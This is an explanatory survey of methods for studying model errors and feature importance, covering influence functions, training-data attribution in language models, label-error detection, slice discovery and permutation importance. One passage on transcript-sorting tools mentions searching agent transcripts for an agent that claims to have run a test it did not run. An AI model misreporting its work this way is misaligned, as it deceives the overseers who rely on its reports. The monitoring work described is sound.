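Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, the collection behind these displays, in December 2025. It covers every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each autoencoder has from about 16,000 to a million directions, with a target of roughly 10 to 150 active at a time. The release also includes transcoders, which imitate the computation inside part of a layer instead of rebuilding its activations, and crosscoders, which learn directions shared by several layers. Both help researchers trace how one direction affects another. The team has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

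Anthropic is working on a more direct kind of description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that turns a language model's activations into sentences. In the accompanying announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic says that it has learned a great deal from sparse autoencoders, but that their outputs "don't speak for themselves". The company is still developing them, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026), published a month later, includes preliminary work on a new version.

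## The case for studying errors: trends and outliers in predictions

A model can have high average accuracy and still perform badly for one group. Suppose a lender's model makes correct predictions for 95% of 1,000 borrowers. It could be correct for 97% of the 900 who have an employer but only 77% of the 100 who are self-employed. An importance score for employment status would not reveal this, because it measures how much the model relies on that feature, not where the model goes wrong.

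Some researchers begin with the model's errors. A large error may come from a wrong label, a kind of case that was rare in the training data, or a pattern the model failed to learn, and each needs a different fix.

### Residuals, leverage and Cook's distance

Analysts usually plot the residuals (actual minus predicted outcomes) against the predictions or against a feature. If the residuals curve, the model has missed a bend in the relationship, and if they fan out, its errors grow along the axis. For yes-or-no outcomes the residuals fall into two bands that are hard to read, so it is better to group the cases and compare each group's average predicted risk with its actual default rate.

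The most damaging case in the data can have a small residual, because an unusual case can pull the model towards itself during fitting. Suppose a lender fits a straight line to predict savings from income, both in thousands. For borrowers A to D, savings equal income. Borrower E earns 100, but a clerk forgot to enter her savings.

| Borrower | Income | Recorded savings | Prediction without E | Prediction with E | Residual with E | Leverage | Cook's distance |
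|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 26 | −16 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | −4 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| E | 100 | 0 | 100 | 8 | −8 | 0.92 | 17.25 |

Including E in the data changes the line's slope from 1 to −0.2, so the model predicts that people who earn more save less. Yet A and D both have larger residuals than E.

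Leverage measures how unusual a case's features are. With one feature, it is

h = 1/n + (x − average x)² / (sum of (x − average x)² over all cases)

Leverage also equals the amount by which a case's own prediction rises when its outcome rises by 1. E's leverage of 0.92 means that her recorded savings almost entirely determine the line's height at her income. Leverage does not depend on the outcomes, so if the clerk had entered her savings correctly, E would have had the same leverage without distorting the line.

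Cook's distance combines leverage with the residual, e:

D = e² / (p × s²) × h / (1 − h)²

Here p is the number of coefficients, which is 2 for a line, and s² is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p. The result measures how far all the predictions move when the analyst deletes the case and refits the line. E's distance is 36 times the next largest, so hers is the first file for the lender to check. Her record may still be correct, since some people with high incomes have no savings.

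### Influence functions

For a linear regression, these formulas give the effect of deleting a case without refitting. No such formulas exist for neural networks, and retraining a network once for every training case would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an approximation that statisticians had developed in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small data sets. The approximation estimates how the model's loss on a given test case would change if a given training case had been left out.

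The derivation assumes that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss.

1. At the lowest point, the gradients of the loss for the individual training cases average zero, so no small change in the parameters would help.
2. Reducing the weight on one case, z, upsets this balance, and the parameters have to move to restore it.
3. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It gives the change in the average gradient for any small move of the parameters, so its inverse gives the move that cancels a given imbalance.
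4. Multiplying that move by the gradient of the loss on the test case gives the change in the test loss.

Removing a case entirely takes away a weight of 1/n, which leads to

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × g(test)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(z)

where g(test) and g(z) are the gradients for the test case and the training case. A positive value means that the training case was helping. Koh and Liang show for logistic regression that a training case has more influence when the model fits it badly and when few other cases resemble it. They also show why the Hessian matters. In a model that separated handwritten 1s from 7s, leaving it out made every training image of a 7 seem helpful for recognising a 7, when many were harmful.

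The approximation extrapolates from a tiny change in a case's weight to its full deletion, which fails for extreme cases. In the savings example, deleting E raises the prediction at her income from 8 to 100, an increase of 92. The influence function predicts an increase of only 7.4, which is her leverage, h, times the size of her residual. The true change is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − h), which is 12.5 for E but only 1.002 for a typical borrower in a dataset of a thousand.

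Computing the Hessian is infeasible for a large network, because with a million parameters it would have a trillion entries. Koh and Liang use an iterative method that estimates H⁻¹ × g(test) without forming the Hessian. They compute this estimate once per test case, then multiply the result by the gradient of each training case.

One of Koh and Liang's examples shows how measuring the influence of training data helps to explain a group of errors. They trained a logistic regression to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. The data contained 24 children under 10, of whom three had returned. They removed 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the retrained model misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was hard to see from the coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the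 one for being a child. But for a misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

Koh and Liang also used influence to find wrong labels. They took 4,147 training emails labelled as spam or not and flipped the labels of a random 10%. They then simulated a person checking the emails one by one and correcting the flipped labels. They ranked the emails by an estimate of how much the loss on each would rise if the model had not trained on it, with the highest first. A large rise suggests that the model can fit the email only by memorising it. In 40 repeats, checking in this order repaired the data after fewer checks than going through the emails at random or starting with those that had the highest training loss.

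Random flips are easier to detect than most real mistakes, which tend to occur in ambiguous cases. The score can also miss an extreme case. Among the five borrowers, it would rank E third, behind A and D, because the approximation is poor for a point with her leverage.

### Influence and retraining in deep networks

The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which is true for logistic regression but not for deep networks. Koh and Liang still tested it on a small image network with 2,616 parameters, and the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

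Larger networks gave worse results. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) picked the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a test image. They removed each image in turn and briefly continued training the network from its final weights. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects for the test image with the highest loss. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs.

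| Network, from shallow to deep | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

These networks were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In a tiny network trained on flower measurements, dropping the penalty lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.51. The choice of test image also made a large difference.

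On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. The influence function may not be the only cause of these low correlations. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes on the complete data, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68. Removing a single photograph probably has a much smaller effect, so retraining could not measure it reliably.

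Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence estimates accurately measure something other than the effect of retraining. They split the gap between influence and retraining into five parts. Only two are errors in the estimates, from the straight-line approximation and the iterative calculation, and both were small. The other three were much larger.

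- Starting point: influence describes a move from the trained weights, while retraining from scratch can end up somewhere else altogether.
- Damping: analysts add a constant to the Hessian so that they can invert it, which amounts to penalising any large move of the weights.
- Unfinished training: most networks stop before they reach a lowest point, so further training changes them even if no case is removed.

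Bae and colleagues then define the quantity that the formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response. It is the set of weights that minimises

(average distance from the old predictions) − ε × (loss on case z) + (λ/2) × (squared distance from the old weights)

Under squared error, the distance between predictions is their squared difference. The second term favours worse performance on case z, while the other terms keep the model's remaining predictions and its weights close to their previous values. The comparison with the influence estimates on MNIST used rank correlations.

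| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each figure is based on only 20 deleted images, so the differences between networks mean little, but the contrast between the columns is clear. Bae and colleagues point out that the new quantity is still useful for finding mislabelled or influential examples. That seems right for a lender looking for bad records, but the quantity doesn't help a lender who must delete a customer's data and wants to know how the retrained model will treat everybody else.

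In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) predict almost exactly how deleting training cases changes a model's test loss. They fix the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so that only the choice of training cases can change the result. They then score each training case by differentiating the test loss with respect to the weight on that case, through every step of training, and add up the scores in a group to predict the effect of deleting it. When they deleted random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and retrained, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

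Deep networks are therefore not inherently unpredictable in this respect. But the method requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, which many standard ones do not, and it predicts what would have happened in one particular run. Explaining each prediction also requires a pass through the training run that takes about as much compute as training itself. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed to explain many predictions. A single pass can measure a weighted mixture of the influences on several predictions, and the paper's method estimates the individual influences from a small number of well-chosen mixtures. It outperformed the computationally feasible alternatives on an image network and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

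### Tracing a language model's output to its training text

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled the approximate method up to large language models. Engineers would like to use it to find the training documents behind a model's false or harmful statement. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that recent studies have found only a weak match between influence estimates and the effects of changing the training data.

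Researchers cannot easily tell whether a data attribution method has found the right documents, because nobody knows where a model learned a given fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model could only have learned each fact from the documents that state it. The researchers then asked the model about each fact and counted how many of the fact's N source documents were among the N documents the method scored highest.

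TRAK, a popular method, found about 90% of the documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. The score for EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25, an ordinary keyword search that doesn't use the model, did well throughout.

The fall with repetition is partly justified. If 50 documents teach the same fact, deleting any one of them would hardly change the model's answer, so each has little influence in the original sense. The same thing happens when two features carry the same information and an analyst drops one.

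Yu and colleagues did find a real flaw in the standard methods, though. These methods average over the whole document, but the evidence for a fact usually sits in a few tokens. The usual loss, −log p, makes this worse, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token. Its gradient is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore counts for a hundredth of what it would under the log-odds, even if it states the fact. In one test, a simple method that compares gradients found 1% of the source documents. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document raised this to 30%, switching to the log-odds raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

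In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, one on the full training text and another on the text without any sentence that had a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun like "himself". For test sentences that only the model trained on the full text got right, they checked whether the ten most influential training sentences had the property. For phrases such as "there are few", up to 86% of these influential sentences did. For reflexives, at most 30% did, while keyword search scored 100%.

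Many of the other sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Facts were harder to trace. With one of the better methods, only 19% of the top sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. But removing the sentences about a fact lowered the models' accuracy on such facts by less than four percentage points, so the models must have learned many answers from indirect evidence. A list of influential sentences is a reasonable starting point for an investigation, but it does not establish where the model learned something.

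Different methods can also give different lists. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, which is a serious concern if payments to authors ever depend on the scores.

### Finding wrong labels from predicted probabilities

Confident learning, developed by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, finds mislabelled cases without gradients, using only the labels and a model's predicted probabilities. Suppose a lender sorts scanned documents into payslips and bank statements, and some of the labels are wrong.

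1. Train the model by cross-validation, so that the prediction for each document comes from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the documents that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. If a document's probability for some other class reaches that class's threshold, count it as a suspected error.
4. Tabulate the given labels against the suspected true ones, to estimate how often each kind of confusion occurs.

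Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for payslips and 0.6 for bank statements, because the model is less sure about statements. The method flags a document labelled "payslip" if the model gives it a 0.7 probability of being a statement, but not a document labelled "statement" with a 0.8 probability of being a payslip, even though the model disagrees with both labels. Separate thresholds stop the method from flagging a whole class just because the model is unsure about it.

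The method suits labels that someone could verify by looking at the example again. Applying it to loan outcomes would be a mistake, because three in ten borrowers with a 70% risk of default will repay, and their records are correct.

In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied the method to the test sets of ten widely used benchmarks and asked people to review the documents and images it flagged. The reviewers confirmed that about half were mislabelled. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the ImageNet validation set, or about 3,000 of its 50,000 images. With that many wrong labels, a difference of one percentage point between two good models may be weak evidence of which is better.

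### Discovering slices

If the errors are not isolated, the next step is to look for groups of cases that share a cause. When the lender has a column for employment status, it can compare error rates between employment groups. Photographs and text have no such columns, so an algorithm has to find the group, or slice, and describe it. Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this in three stages.

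1. Embed: a network trained on pictures with captions turns each image into a list of numbers. The same network can place phrases in the same space, so that a photograph of a car at night lies near the words "a car at night".
2. Cluster: a mixture model sorts the images into groups whose members have similar embeddings, similar labels and similar predictions.
3. Describe: the algorithm subtracts the average embedding of the whole class from that of the group, and looks for phrases that point in the direction of the difference.

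The clustering stage assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden groups and maximises the likelihood of the data, where

likelihood of an image = Σ over groups k of P(k) × P(embedding | k) × [P(label | k) × P(prediction | k)]^γ

If γ is zero, the algorithm groups images only by content, and errors may be spread thinly across all the groups. If γ is very large, it puts all errors of one kind together, even if the images are unrelated. A moderate value tends to produce coherent groups that the model predicts badly.

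As a toy example of how the description works, suppose each image has two numbers, the first measuring "car" and the second "night". If the average car image is at (1, 0.1) and the average car image in the slice is at (1, 0.8), the difference is (0, 0.7). The phrase "a car", at (1, 0), scores 0 against this difference, while "at night", at (0, 1), scores 0.7. Without the subtraction, "a car" would have scored highest, even though it describes every image in the class.

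Domino's developers tested it by training models to perform poorly on known slices of the data, then checking whether the algorithm could recover those slices. It identified only 36% of the 1,235 slices, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Its descriptions are also limited to the phrases it is given and the distinctions its embedding captures. For example, an embedding trained on everyday photographs may place two very different X-rays close together.

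A group of cases can also have a high error rate by chance. If a model has a 5% error rate everywhere, a random group of 20 cases has a 1.6% probability of containing four or more errors. Among 200 such groups, about three would appear to have an error rate of at least 20%. An algorithm that uses the errors to form its groups will find even more of these, so an analyst should measure a group's error rate again on fresh data. Trials with people are needed to test whether knowing about such a group helps anyone repair a model.

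### Clustering heatmaps

Slice discovery cannot find a fault that produces correct answers. A classifier may use a shortcut that works just as well on the test set if the test images come from the same source as the training images. To detect the shortcut, an analyst has to compare the reasons for the predictions.

Spectral relevance analysis, which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies clustering to explanations of single predictions.

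1. For each image that the model assigns to a class, compute a heatmap that scores every pixel's contribution to the prediction.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common small size, so that only the rough location of the evidence remains.
3. Link each heatmap to its most similar neighbours, and split the resulting network into clusters that have few links between them.
4. Look at some images and heatmaps from each cluster.

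They applied it to an older type of image classifier that had been trained on a public collection of photographs and recognised horses with good accuracy. In some clusters, the heatmaps highlighted a horse and its rider, or the fences of a riding course. In others, they highlighted a lower corner, where about a fifth of the collection's horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. The classifier had learned to use the tag as evidence of a horse. Erasing the tag from a horse photograph changed the prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a car made the classifier predict a horse.

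The erasing and pasting are the strongest part of this evidence, because a heatmap on its own might be wrong. Other attribution methods could have produced different heatmaps and clusters. The tag was also easy to find because it always appeared in roughly the same place. If it had moved around the picture, the shrunken heatmaps would have had little in common, and the analyst might not have seen a cluster.

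### Summarising transcripts of language models

A language model's errors are spread over long conversations, and an agent that writes software may produce hundreds of pages in a single task. Nobody can read thousands of these transcripts, so developers use other language models to sort them. Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024, summarises each conversation in a sentence or two, embeds and clusters the summaries, and has a model name the clusters and arrange them in a hierarchy. Docent, which the research organisation Transluce released in 2025, is designed for agents. A user describes a behaviour in plain words, such as "the agent claims to have run a test that it did not run", and the software searches the transcripts for examples and groups them.

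These tools follow the same steps as slice discovery, with summaries in place of images, but they add a source of error because the model that reads the transcripts can misclassify them. Suppose an agent fakes a test in 100 of 100,000 transcripts, and the model flags all 100 but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag about 2,100 transcripts, 95% of them wrongly. An engineer should therefore read a random sample from any cluster before trusting its name or size.

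## First dispute: what to do when features are correlated

Suppose a hospital's model uses sex and pregnancy status to predict a patient's risk, and half the patients are men. To measure the importance of pregnancy status by permutation, an analyst shuffles that column, and the shuffled data then contains about as many pregnant men as pregnant women. The model's predictions for the pregnant men affect the importance score, even though the training data contained no such patients. Hooker and Mentch (2019) use this example in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* to argue against permutation importance. Borgonovo and colleagues add the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

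Researchers disagree about whether predictions for such records spoil the score, and experiments can help answer that question. They also disagree about how much credit a feature deserves for information it shares with other features, and the answer depends on what the score is for.

### Ten features with known effects

Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a formula with ten features:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + a little noise

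The remaining feature, x₆, has no effect. Each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all are independent except x₁ and x₂, whose correlation is either 0 or 0.9. For each correlation, Hooker and Mentch drew 2,000 observations and trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression. They ranked the features by permutation importance, repeated the simulation and averaged the ranks.

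They prove that a feature's expected score in a linear model is twice its squared coefficient times its variance. For the true formula, this gives 0.17 for each of x₁ to x₅ and 0.24 for x₉. The calculation does not depend on correlation, so x₁ and x₂ should have the same expected score as x₃, x₄ and x₅ in both settings.

All three models ranked the features correctly when the features were independent, but only the linear regression did so with a correlation of 0.9. The forest and the network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, which has a larger effect.

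### Predictions where there are no data

To find the cause, Hooker and Mentch used a simpler outcome, x₁ plus noise, and added an irrelevant feature, x₂, that correlated 0.9 with x₁. They trained forests on 200 cases, nearly all with x₁ and x₂ both low or both high. Shuffling also produced cases where one was low and the other high.

A tree has few or no training cases in those corners, so it predicts the average of whichever cases its splits group with that corner. At x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9, some trees average cases where both features are low, and others average cases where both are high. If three quarters of the trees predict 0.1 and the rest predict 0.9, the forest predicts 0.3, although the true average is 0.1. Shuffling x₂ raised the error because the forest's predictions depended on x₂ in the corners, even though they didn't where it had data.

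Neural networks had a different problem. Networks trained on separate samples made similar predictions near the data, but their predictions varied much more in the corners of the feature space. This variation also raises the loss when a feature is shuffled.

Extrapolation only partly explains why x₁ and x₂ both rose in the ten-feature simulation, where both have real effects. Hooker and Mentch suggest that the two correlated features also carry a stronger joint signal than any other feature, so the forest splits on them more often and fits their combined effect better at the ends of the range.

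More data helped, but slowly. In another version, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, so that both should rank below x₃, x₄ and x₅, and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000 cases. In small samples, any correlation tended to push the pair too high in the ranking. Larger samples removed this error when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the pair's average rank (counting up from the least important feature) stayed at 5 or above, although the coefficients imply a rank of 4.

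Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the main simulation and again found inflated scores in the forest, but not in the neural network. The network's average squared error on new data was about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise and therefore the lowest error possible, while the forest's was 0.12. The network had evidently learned something very close to the true formula, which also gives correct predictions in the corners. Whether correlated features inflate a flexible model's scores therefore depends on how that model extrapolates.

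A model can predict well and still extrapolate badly. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interactions to Boston house prices, and it explained about 92% of the variance in test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is 84, so the model's predictions on the shuffled data were much worse than predicting the average price for every house. When they shuffled in a way that kept the records realistic, the error rose by 0.72. The first kind of shuffling affected a forest trained on the same data much less, probably because a forest averages observed prices and so cannot predict one outside their range.

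SHAP had the same problem, because it also mixes values from different records. To explain the regression's prediction for a house worth $8,800, it used altered records, one of which had a predicted price of about minus $1 million.

An analyst can look for this fault by plotting the predictions before and after the shuffle, as Borgonovo and colleagues did, or by training several models and checking whether they agree on the shuffled records, though models that agree could still be wrong. If the unusual combinations are rare, the analyst could check the predictions against new data. A lender, for example, could look for high earners in poor districts. This check isn't available for impossible combinations, such as people who left school before they were born.

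### Three terms in one score

Permutation importance faces another objection besides extrapolation. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2022) split it into three terms, only one of which is the quantity they want. The split applies even to a model that makes the best possible predictions everywhere.

Consider cases that have the same values for every feature except the one being shuffled. Among them, the prediction before the shuffle and the prediction after it are independent draws from two distributions. The expected squared difference between two independent draws is the sum of their variances plus the squared difference between their averages. Under squared error, permutation importance is therefore the sum of

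- the variance of the original predictions among such cases, which is the total Sobol index, or the predictive power lost when the feature is unavailable;
- the variance of the predictions after the shuffle;
- the squared gap between the two averages,

with each term averaged over the population.

In the earlier example, Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, where both features are normal with variance 1, the terms for X₁ are easy to calculate.

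| Correlation | Total Sobol index | Variance after the shuffle | Squared gap | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 2.00 |

As the correlation rises, X₁ adds less to what X₂ already provides, but the growing gap offsets this and the total stays at 2. According to Reyero Lobo and colleagues, Bénard's group considers the total Sobol index the best quantity for finding the smallest set of useful predictors. The last column would not help someone choose which measurements to keep.

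This affects how to read the evidence from Borgonovo and colleagues. They use twice the total Sobol index as the ground truth for their simulation, and for x₁ and x₂ this value drops from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises to 0.9. Unrestricted shuffling still gave a score near 0.167 for the linear regression, even though that model extrapolates almost perfectly. The score is wrong by their standard because shuffling estimates a different quantity, so improving the model would not remove the difference.

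### The price of conditioning

Hooker and Mentch tested four alternatives that avoid impossible records. One, conditional importance, replaces a feature's values with ones that fit the other features. The others retrain the model after dropping the feature (LOCO), shuffling it, or replacing its values with ones that fit the other features. All four gave similar rankings and lowered the scores of x₁ and x₂ when the two were correlated.

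These methods greatly lowered the scores of the correlated features, x₁ and x₂. At a correlation of 0.9, the true conditional importance is 0.033 for x₁ and 0.044 for x₇, according to Borgonovo and colleagues' figures, although x₁ has twice the coefficient. A reader who took the ranking as a list of effects would think x₁ and x₂ mattered less than every feature except the one that does nothing. Yet dropping both from the true formula would raise the squared error by about 0.32, compared with 0.017 for dropping either one alone. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and retrain, because no score for single features can recover the joint effect.

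The choice can change how features rank in real data. In hourly records of bicycle rentals, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature ranked high when they shuffled it in a trained forest, but low when they also retrained the forest. Other columns, such as the month, probably carry much of the same information.

Conditional SAGE has the opposite problem. It credits useless features, as it did with postcode in the invented town. Reyero Lobo and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome equal to X₁ and an irrelevant feature X₂, where both features are normal and their correlation is 0.6. Let both have mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ explains all of the outcome's variance. With X₂ alone, the best prediction is 0.6 × X₂, which explains 0.6² = 0.36 of it. SAGE adds the features in both possible orders and averages how much each one contributes.

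| | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Added first | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Added second | 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Reyero Lobo and colleagues regard the credit for X₂ as a potential false discovery, since dropping X₂ would not make predictions worse. But the score of 0.18 is reasonable if the question is whether X₂ could substitute for X₁. If X₁ became too expensive to measure, X₂ could replace over a third of its predictive power, which a score of zero would not reflect.

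### What a permutation score reveals

Ewald and colleagues and Reyero Lobo and colleagues draw opposite conclusions about what permutation importance can show.

Ewald and colleagues point out that a feature can have a high score without any association with the outcome. In their counterexample, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the outcome is unrelated to both, and the model predicts x₁ − x₂. On real records the prediction is always zero, which is the best possible, and the squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ breaks the match and raises the error to 3, so x₁ gets a score of 3 − 1 = 2. A positive score does establish an association if the feature is independent of the other features among cases with the same outcome, but they consider such assumptions unrealistic in most applications.

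They also argue that no score can show both whether a feature is associated with the outcome on its own and whether it adds information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. Under certain assumptions, they link permutation importance to the first, so they conclude that it is unsuitable for detecting the second.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that permutation importance detects the second kind of association. They argue that if a feature adds nothing to the others, the best possible model's predictions do not depend on it, so shuffling it leaves its score at zero. If the feature does add something, and the outcome is a function of the features plus independent noise, that model's predictions depend on it and shuffling it must raise the error. They also show that under the assumptions Ewald and colleagues need for a score of zero to rule out an association, it rules out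 both kinds, so that result does not show which kind permutation importance detects.

The proofs are about different models, so they do not contradict each other. Ewald and colleagues allow any fixed model, including x₁ − x₂. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider only the best model, and they exclude exact copies by assuming that no feature is a function of the others. The two groups disagree about whether trained models are close enough to the best one to ignore useless features.

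The simulation by Ewald and colleagues has evidence for both sides. One of its features, X₃, is associated with the outcome only through another feature, X₄. Permutation importance gave X₃ a score near zero, as Reyero Lobo and colleagues would predict. But in the linear model, the cancelling term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ described earlier gave two irrelevant features positive scores. A guarantee that holds with unlimited data is little help here, because chance coefficients like these shrink slowly, on average in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Ewald and colleagues trained on 7,000 cases, so reducing 0.36 to 0.036 would take around 700,000 cases.

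Reyero Lobo and colleagues got better results in their main simulation, which had 5,000 cases, ten features and a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring features. With boosted trees, a useless feature had a permutation importance of about zero. The year also scored zero in the bicycle data, but this is weak evidence because the version Ewald and colleagues used also counts the days since records began. That count determines the year, so a model doesn't need the year as a separate feature. A more convincing test added an artificial feature that was correlated with the real ones but had no effect, and it led to the same conclusion.

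Analysts can run that last test on their own data, using an artificial feature as strongly correlated as the real ones that worry them. If the artificial feature scores well above zero, the model has not learned to ignore useless features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also concede that they know of no fully valid significance test for permutation importance, and that an ordinary t-test gives too many false positives, particularly when features are highly correlated.

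### Shuffling within limits

Borgonovo and colleagues reject unrestricted shuffling. They modify the residual-shuffling sampler used for conditional importance so that it cannot produce values outside a feature's range.

1. Replace each value by its normal score, the point on a standard bell curve with the same percentile. An income at the 16th percentile becomes about −1.
2. Predict the feature's normal scores from those of the other features.
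3. Shuffle the residuals among the cases and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back into the original units by percentile.

Even an extreme result in the third step becomes one of the lowest or highest incomes in the data, so the method never produces an impossible income. In the ten-feature simulation, the resulting scores nearly matched the true conditional importances for the linear regression and the neural network, but varied more for the forest.

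Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the normal scores are jointly normal. Many relationships don't meet this condition, such as a feature that is high when another is either very low or very high. Restricted shuffling fixes the extrapolation problem, but it lowers the scores of redundant features, as every form of conditional importance does, so it doesn't settle how correlated features should share credit.

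### Removing the effect of correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman regard the low scores of redundant features as a distortion. As Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe their proposal, a feature's importance should not depend on its correlation with the others, and in a linear model it should equal the squared coefficient. One of their scores is

(total Sobol index) / (variance of the feature that the other features cannot predict)

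For Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise with a correlation of 0.9, the score is 0.19/0.19 = 1 for each feature, which is the squared coefficient. The division also magnifies errors. At a correlation of 0.99, the denominator is about 0.02, so an error of 0.01 in the total Sobol index changes the score by 0.5.

Borgonovo and colleagues state that, for a perfect model under squared error, ordinary permutation importance is twice another of Verdinelli and Wasserman's scores. If so, the method they reject measures something other statisticians want. But the equality seems to hold only under a further condition. If the outcome is the product of two standard normal features with correlation ρ, permutation importance is 2 + 2ρ², which does depend on the correlation.

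A score that ignores correlation also describes a population in which pregnancy is unrelated to sex. Estimating it directly requires predictions for people who are missing from the data, such as pregnant men.

Du and colleagues propose another method, disentangled feature importance. They transform the correlated features into independent hidden ones, compute the total Sobol index of each hidden feature, and divide that importance among the original features according to how strongly each varies with the hidden one. When the outcome equals X₁ and the irrelevant feature X₂ has a correlation of 0.6 with X₁, their formula for linear models gives the two hidden features importances of 0.9 and 0.1. X₁ receives 90% of the first hidden feature's importance and 10% of the second's, for a total of 0.82, and X₂ receives the remaining 0.18. These scores equal those from conditional SAGE, so anyone who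 considers X₂'s 0.18 a false discovery will object to this method too.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that the result also depends on the choice of hidden features. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂ and the two features are identical, with variance 1. With the shared value as a hidden feature, their method gives each feature a score of 4, the full variance of the outcome. Under the formula for linear models, each score approaches 2 as the correlation approaches 1. LOCO and conditional importance would give both features zero. Du and colleagues intend their scores to show which measurements carry a signal, and warn against using them to decide which to keep.

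The table compares the scores under the best possible model, with normal features that have a variance of 1.

| Score | Y = X₁, correlation 0.6: X₁ | Y = X₁, correlation 0.6: X₂ | Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, correlation 0.9: each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.64 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Verdinelli and Wasserman's ratio | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Conditional SAGE | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.90 |
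| Disentangled importance, linear formula | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.90 |

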